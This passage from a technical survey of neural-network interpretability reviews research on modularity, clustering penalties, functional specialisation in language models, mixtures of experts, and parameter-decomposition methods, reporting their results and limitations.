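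Measures of the same kind mostly agreed about which neurons belong together, but measures of different kinds agreed little. This disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The modules a researcher finds in networks like these therefore depend largely on which kind of measure they use. The networks were small, and digit recognition may not divide naturally into parts, so the two kinds of measure might agree better on a more structured task.

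Lange and colleagues expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons, but it increased Q more than any other setting they tried. They attribute the increase to neurons within each cluster becoming near-copies of one another, so that the next layer could still get the information when some of them were missing. The number of clusters hardly changed. They suggest that the same process may explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in the experiments by Filan and colleagues. If so, part of the apparent modularity is just redundancy, and redundancy makes a network harder to study by ablation.

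### Rewarding clusters during training

If ordinary training does not produce clear modules, engineers can impose them. Some architectures combine separate networks with a mechanism that selects which to use, and others fix in advance which parts may communicate. Such designs are hard to apply to existing models, so Filan and colleagues looked for methods that don't change the architecture.

The first was a penalty on the size of the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. If the k-th smallest eigenvalue is low, the graph divides easily into k parts. Gradient descent can reduce this eigenvalue because it changes smoothly with the weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph, and so can change the penalty, without changing what the network computes. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled every hidden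 neuron to a standard size before measuring the eigenvalues.

In small pruned networks, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven out of ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, up from four. Accuracy on new digits fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which means over 50% more errors, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss as small. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy and still lowered the n-cut, but most of the networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

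A simpler method worked better. Before training, the researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which leaves the average weight size unchanged. They then trained the network as usual. After pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The method had little effect in convolutional networks.

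The researchers assigned the tags that define these clusters before training. The arbitrary division evidently did little to hinder the network, which is convenient for engineers but gives no reason to expect each cluster to perform a separate task.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, took a similar approach to larger models. They define the clusterability of a weight matrix as

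C = (sum of squared weights inside modules) / (sum of all squared weights)

and train the network to minimise

L = prediction error − λC

where λ sets how much modularity counts. Squaring makes a strong connection between modules especially expensive. The modules are equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, fixed in advance, because starting from clusters that an algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage.

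By this measure, ordinary networks are barely modular. When spectral clustering divided Pythia-70m, a small language model, into four clusters, C was 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. C rose to 0.97 after two passes of fine-tuning with the new loss. With eight clusters, it rose from 0.12 to 0.95.

How much training for modularity hurt performance depended on the model. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition with remainders, as on a clock face) perfectly while all its components became completely clusterable. In GPT-2 small, clusterability (C) could rise by different amounts in different layers before performance suffered, and usually further for matrices leading into an MLP than for those leading out. A modular version of Gemma, a newer language model, performed worse than the ordinary one.

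### Smaller circuits without specialisation

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute and counted the remaining weights. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the modular one. Smaller circuits are easier to search for, much as in the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained.

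The evidence for specialisation was weaker. An early abstract claimed "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". One module seemed to specialise in deer, since the network could recognise them with only that module active but not without it. But an equal block of neurons in an ordinary network might also matter more for some classes than for others, so the result needs a control. The final version includes controls and reports smaller circuits, but no more task specialisation than in comparable groups from non-modular models.

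The GPT-2 results show how hard such evidence can be to interpret. According to the main text, the modular model can handle most examples with one or two of its four modules, while the ordinary model often needs three or four. An appendix instead counts the modules that give a wrong answer when switched on alone. If the appendix is right, a count of one means that any of the other three modules could handle the example alone, which would be redundancy, nearly the opposite of specialisation.

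Modular weights might not produce modular functions, for two reasons. The new loss applied only to chosen matrices, so in language models the attention heads could still carry information between modules. The loss also rewards separation between modules, but not differences in what they do. Lange and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always keep their functions separate.

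Golechha and colleagues also argue mathematically that modularity simplifies what a network can compute. A layer of 64 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns of active and inactive neurons, while four separate modules of 16 neurons have up to 2¹⁶ patterns each, or 262,144 in total. That total applies when a researcher can study each module in isolation. But patterns in different modules can still occur together in any combination, so the whole layer may have as many as before. The reduction depends on the modules being independent, which the experiments on specialisation give little reason to assume.

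### Modules in agents that navigate

Structure and function matched much better in a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks (two hidden layers of 32 neurons each) to move around a grid. One task was to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and another was to go to the correct key out of two.

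They placed every neuron at a point in space and penalised each weight by approximately

log(distance × |w| + 1)

The logarithm penalizes one strong connection less than several weak ones. At a distance of 1, two weights of size 1 add 1.39 to the penalty, while a single weight of size 2 adds 1.10. A penalty on squared weights favors several weak connections instead. During training, the program also swapped the positions of neurons within a layer whenever that reduced the total penalty. The most modular networks required both the distance penalty and the swaps.

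As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down. In a three-dimensional version, a third module handled moving forward and backward. The modules separated completely in the obstacle tasks. In the task with keys, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, because neither could choose a direction without it. The researchers then changed weights inside the modules to confirm what each one did.

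Standard clustering software worked poorly even with networks this clear, often splitting a module into pieces that spanned too few layers. Soligo and colleagues improved the results by merging neighbouring pieces when that made the modules more isolated and a closer match to groups of neurons with correlated activations.

Average reward fell moderately as the penalty rose, and the networks gave more weight to the goal and less to the obstacles. Training an agent to be more interpretable could therefore make it collide more often. The task was unusually easy to divide, because the network received each object's coordinates as separate inputs and each action moved the agent along a single axis. A network working from camera images would first have to extract those coordinates, and its modules might not separate as neatly.

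### Specialised neurons in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of functional specialisation in current models. In people, different brain networks support language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks to test whether six language models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, also use different neurons for these four domains.

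Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used gradient-based attribution to estimate how much swapping each MLP neuron's value between the two prompts would change the model's preference for one answer over the other. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the sets.

Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. An algorithm that grouped the tasks using only this overlap largely recovered the four domains. The researchers then replaced the top neurons for one task with their values from the alternative prompt and measured the effect on every other task.

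| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the losses were 25.9% within domains and 2.5% between domains. All six models showed this pattern, and mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

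The neurons might track topics rather than reasoning, because tasks in one domain share vocabulary. GPT-2 helps test this because it represents the meanings of words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues also found that the overlap carried information beyond the similarity of the prompts. However, GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models, so its ability to reason is not the only difference between them.

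The figures are also compatible with a lot of sharing between tasks. Two random sets of this size would overlap by less than 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Two tasks from the same domain still have mostly different top neurons. The method also selects neurons whose activations differ between two nearly identical prompts, so it will rarely select neurons that have the same function in both, such as recognising that the text contains a sum. These neurons are the most likely to serve every domain.

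These groups are specialised, but nobody has shown that they are structural modules. Han and colleagues did not examine the weights, and most of the neurons for all four domains are in the same middle and late layers, where they read from and write to the same residual stream. Large language models may therefore have much functional specialisation but very little clustering in their weights, the reverse of what Golechha and colleagues produced.

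The finding bears on one biological theory, that brain regions specialise because activating few neurons saves energy. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that pressure to save energy is not necessary for specialisation. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) followed the specialised groups through early training and found that they changed only in domains where the model's errors were falling. This agrees with the earlier experiments on noise, in which clusters appeared only when a network learned something.

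Other work has searched for modules without choosing the domains in advance. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into groups and had a language model describe each group from the texts that activated it most. Every group received a recognisable label. When the number of groups was raised from ten to 20, the programming group split into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. However, the researchers chose the number of groups, and the labels are evidence of which texts correlate with a group's activity, not of what the group contributes to the output.

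### Mixtures of experts

Many current language models are mixtures of experts, so they have modules built in. The evidence is mixed on whether each expert handles its own subject, such as law or chemistry. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that remains the same across domains. It also cites earlier findings that experts often respond to unrelated things and that routing matches human subject areas only weakly.

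*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures an expert's specialisation twice, once from the tokens the router sends to it and once from the words its output makes more likely. An expert for a subject should score highly on both. If it scores highly only on the first, the router has sorted the tokens, but the expert may not be doing anything specific to that subject. inneratom-ai had raised a similar concern about individual neurons.

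An expert may also be too large a unit to treat as a single module. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for neurons that serve particular domains within experts that serve several. Some of the sharing between domains came from tokens common to all of them, as one would expect if experts specialised in kinds of token. But even on those common tokens, most of the difference between domains remained, so experts are also partly tied to subject matter. Removing a whole expert could therefore damage performance in several domains, while removing selected neurons inside it might damage it in only one.

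*EMO* (2026) trained a mixture of experts so that its experts would specialize by subject. It required all the tokens in a document to use the same limited pool of experts, without labelling the documents or assigning subjects to the pools. Since a document usually has one subject, experts in the same pool learned to handle related material. The complete model performed as well as a standard mixture of experts, and small subsets of its experts still worked well on their own subjects. This succeeded where a reward for separate weights fell short, probably because the constraint affects which texts each module learns from, whereas a penalty on connections does not push modules to learn different things.

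## Splitting the weights into components that can be ablated separately

The modules in the previous section were groups of whole neurons or whole experts. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights of an ordinary trained network as a sum of parameter components, which may share neurons, attention heads and even single weights. It uses ablation to choose the best split.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. They argue that a network that did would not be modular, and nobody could decompose it into separate functional units. The XOR network fits this assumption because h₂ is 0 on three of the four inputs, and on those inputs the weight of −2 leading out of h₂ contributes nothing.

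Modularity in this sense doesn't require clusters of neurons, because two parts can share the same neurons as long as different inputs use the two parts. Even a lookup table is modular in this sense, since any one input leaves nearly all its entries idle, but those entries need not have anything in common. Modularity therefore makes decomposition possible but doesn't guarantee that the parts will be worth knowing about.

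### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues want the components to meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Every set of components that includes the needed ones gives nearly the same output as the whole network on that input.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons represented three features, shows what these requirements do. The weights that write the features into the neurons form a matrix W:

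| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

One way to split W is by column:

P₁ = (1, 0) × (1, 0, 0)

P₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) × (0, 1, 0)

P₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) × (0, 0, 1)

Each product is a rank-one matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the first list times the j-th number of the second. The second list determines what the component reads from the input, and the first determines what it writes to the neurons. If only feature 1 is present, P₂ and P₃ read 0, so a researcher can ablate either or both, fully or partly, without changing what the neurons receive.

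Splitting W by row, with one component per neuron, also meets the first requirement. But features 2 and 3 each use both neurons, so if the features appear one at a time and equally often, the network needs 5/3 components per input on average, compared with 1 when W is split by column. The column split is therefore better on the second requirement. Treating the whole of W as one component would also need only 1 per input, but it fails the fourth requirement because W has rank two. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find the three columns because it never gives more pieces than the rank.

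### Attribution-based decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the method. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, so it can span any number of layers. In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. One direction in the space of all weights should hold this fact, and removing that direction should affect the network's output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

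The components start out random, and training repeats these steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each component affects the output on the current inputs.
2. Keep the components with the largest effects, add them up, and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring the output closer to the original network's, while also keeping the sum of all components close to the original weights and penalising components of high rank.

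Braun and colleagues tested this on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. In one with five features and two neurons, the components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix (a cosine similarity of 0.998), but they were about 11% too short. The method also recovered 100 separate functions from the 50-neuron toy model mentioned earlier, although the mixing in that model's training labels makes the correct decomposition less clear. In a two-layer version, the method found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

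The method doesn't scale well to large networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and in the worst case the number of components also grows with the network, so memory grows with the square of the number of weights. A model with 67 million weights would then require storing about 4.5 quadrillion numbers. Researchers also have to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and the results are sensitive to this and other settings. Gradient-based estimates of an ablation's effect can also be wrong.

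### Random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, like the columns above. Storing a 768 × 768 matrix takes 589,824 numbers, but storing a rank-one subcomponent of it takes only 1,536. Subcomponents that the network tends to use together can later be combined into full components.

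The method replaces gradient estimates with a second network, trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance on each input. This is a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent by any amount should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay intact. Training multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.6, for example, the mask falls somewhere between 0.6 and 1. Leaving out an extra term that masks one layer at a time, training minimises

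(error in the weights) + β (change in output under the masks) + λ Σ gᵖ

The last term pushes every g towards 0. The middle term pushes g back up wherever random ablation would damage the output. Together they keep g high only for subcomponents the network needs, and nobody has to choose beforehand how many there are. This method recovered the known parts of all the earlier toy models and of two harder ones.

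### Masks chosen to do the most damage

Random masks can miss rare combinations of ablated subcomponents that change the output a lot. Suppose that on some input 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0. Half of them add 0.01 to the output and the other half subtract 0.01, so ablating all of them changes nothing. Random masks typically move the output by about 0.03, but keeping the 50 positive ones and ablating the 50 negative ones moves it by 0.5.

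Adversarial decomposition, the 2026 method, searches for such combinations. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce that difference. The optimiser can't mask a subcomponent with an importance of 1. Training also keeps the random masks to cover the average case. Bushnaq and colleagues report that without adversarial training, the worst masks can make the output worse than random.

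They use a fake decomposition to explain why the test must be so strict. It has one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and is declared unimportant on all others. One more component makes the sum equal the original weights. Each input then needs only one component, and ablating all the others at once does no harm, yet the components don't explain how the network works. The fake decomposition fails when a test leaves some of the supposedly unimportant components on, because they interfere.

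However, a perfect adversary would be too strict. In the example with 100 subcomponents, the small contributions might be interference from circuits that the network isn't using on this input. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they keep the adversary from exploiting such noise by making it use the same values of r for every text in a batch. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should be robust to the ablations people are likely to make in practice.

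The test can also miss redundancy. Suppose subcomponents A and B, in different layers, are duplicates like the neurons discussed earlier. Giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 passes the test under every permitted mask and incurs half the penalty of giving both a 1. The decomposition would then present A as necessary, which it isn't. A high importance is therefore better evidence that a subcomponent belongs to a sufficient set than that the network would fail without it.

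The 2026 method also penalizes subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated functions if no input uses both. A subcomponent needed for 500 tokens adds 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, to the penalty, while two subcomponents that are each needed for 250 tokens add about 3,990 in total, so splitting the functions is now the better option.

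### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these to process a token, or 2.1% of those in use.

The table compares the model with versions rebuilt from its subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss as each rebuilt version.

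| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how much ability is missing despite the similar losses. The researchers' comparison with earlier work is still encouraging. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction had left the equivalent of 10% of training, while this method replaces the matrices in every layer. The comparison is rough because the two models are very different in size.

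Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of subcomponents labelled unimportant are therefore still vital to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this result worse than it should be, although they don't want complete robustness.

They also compared the method with transcoders, which are added networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using a small number of features. When each method used its standard training objective, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This was partly because transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations, while parameter decomposition learns to match the model's final output. When both used the same objectives, the overall advantage disappeared,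 although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

The evidence on splitting is stronger. Larger transcoders used more features, roughly in proportion to their size, while parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether the researchers provided half or four times the usual number. (This excludes subcomponents that activate less than once in a million tokens, so it is lower than the 10,000 above.) If the network had a fixed set of parts, we would expect a stable count, but a stable count doesn't show that the method has found the right parts.

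### Computations spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition adds the most to what other methods offer in attention layers. An attention head determines how much to attend to each earlier token by comparing a query computed at the current token with a key computed at the earlier one. A layer's query and key matrices each contain the weights for all six heads, so one subcomponent can affect several heads.

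Most query and key subcomponents had weights in every head. This alone is weak evidence that heads share computation, since nothing in the method confines a subcomponent to one head. An ablation gave better evidence. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". Ablating a single query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in that head and in all the others that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this pattern. Several heads therefore use the same query subcomponent to attend to recent tokens.

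A second query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but its importance is usually high only after words like "it" or "there", because a query has no effect without a matching key. Two key subcomponents provide the match, one mainly for "it" and the other mainly for "there". Together, the three subcomponents help the model detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", mostly in one head and partly in another. The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

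### Six parts or 150

The adversarial test also changes what counts as a circuit. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that could make the same prediction, and found six. With everything else switched off, these six predict "her" with a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two use the verb to predict a pronoun.

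When an adversary chose which subcomponents to leave on besides the six, the probability of the right word fell below 0.0005. The six can produce that word but can't suppress pathways that favour other words. A search that included the adversary found 150 subcomponents that kept the probability at 0.443.

The researchers think this problem affects much of the literature on circuits, since most tests ablate everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. The larger circuit is more complete but much harder to understand, and the researchers traced only its strongest pathways.

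### An edit by hand

A rank-one subcomponent is easy to edit because it reads from one direction and writes to another. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active at the start of emoticons, such as on the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with the one that makes the model predict "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

This worked, but LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, did better when given enough examples. With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder. Once a decomposition exists, the hand edit needs no labelled examples, which could be useful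 when they are scarce.

### Cost, and whether there are true parts to find

The decomposition took a lot of computation. It used about 13 billion training tokens, a quarter as many as the model, and each training step ran the model several times. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Nobody has explained how that network works, although the masks test its predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues list scaling up as a priority, and suggest that decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts might take less computation.

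Both teams leave open whether a trained network has one correct set of mechanisms. Braun and colleagues write of finding mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues note that calling their components "ground truth" requires accepting that real networks have ground-truth components. The four requirements can conflict, and the researchers decide how much each one counts. They also lack a general measure of simplicity. Rank depends on how the architecture divides the weights into matrices, so the same computation can count as simple in one layer and complicated when spread over two.

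Ablating weights also requires choosing a replacement value, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with parameters removes this need. A fully ablated subcomponent outputs zeros, which may be just as disruptive as setting a neuron to zero. One attention subcomponent in their model seems to act mainly as a constant that keeps later activations at their usual size. Ablating it ruined the prediction of a closing bracket, probably because the size of those activations changed and not because the subcomponent had anything to do with brackets.

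Recent evidence that most neurons have one main function also weakens the case for components that span multiple neurons. If that evidence holds up, neurons may already be usable units in MLP layers. The evidence matters less for attention layers, where heads are much coarser units.

### An alternative grounded in activations

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that adversarial decomposition worked poorly on larger models. They proposed a method that learns features of the activations together with rank-one pieces of the weights. Each feature has its own piece, which is switched on only when the feature is active. The pieces have to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, not that of the whole model, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

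They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. In the first test, a language model saw four texts that activated a component and one that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. In the second test, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. They divided this by the same measurement for randomly chosen components, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

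| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out: adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out: transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Odd one out: activation-grounded | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Precision of edits: adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Precision of edits: activation-grounded | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Adversarial decomposition did no better than chance at editing any of the models, and its components were close to unreadable in the two larger ones. Cao and colleagues also tried ignoring low importances, as the method's inventors had. This raised the first score to 0.53 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.22 in Gemma and 0.26 in Qwen.

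The new method's edits were far from precise in absolute terms. In Qwen, where it did best on single features, about 5% of the total change fell on the intended feature and the rest was spread over thousands of others.

Some of the gap may be due to how Cao and colleagues set up the older method. Its inventors warn that it needs careful tuning, especially of the penalty on importance, but Cao and colleagues used the same penalty for all three models. They also split the GPT-2 matrix into 24,576 pieces, whereas the inventors used 3,072 for a matrix of the same size and advise against a large excess. But a version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better, and in the inventors' tests, providing up to four times the usual number of pieces had little effect. One matrix per model is a small sample, but the poor results on both larger models are a serious warning that the older method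 may scale poorly.

Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and found components that match known steps in the circuit for completing names. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head that helps rule out the repeated name. Other components were too coarse. One responded to any token that follows a name, but the circuit needs information about which name it was.

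The new method achieves its scores partly by dropping two of the four requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and training doesn't test whether unneeded pieces can be ablated in any combination. Under this looser definition, a transcoder also counts as a parameter decomposition. The second omission was deliberate. When Cao and colleagues added random ablations to the transcoder's training, its score on the odd-one-out test fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 in Qwen.

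They still think the ablation requirement could be valuable, because it should let people edit components independently and prevent splitting, but they aren't sure that real networks have components that satisfy it. Their results are good evidence that activations help find readable and editable pieces of a large model's weights, but not that those pieces would pass the adversarial test.
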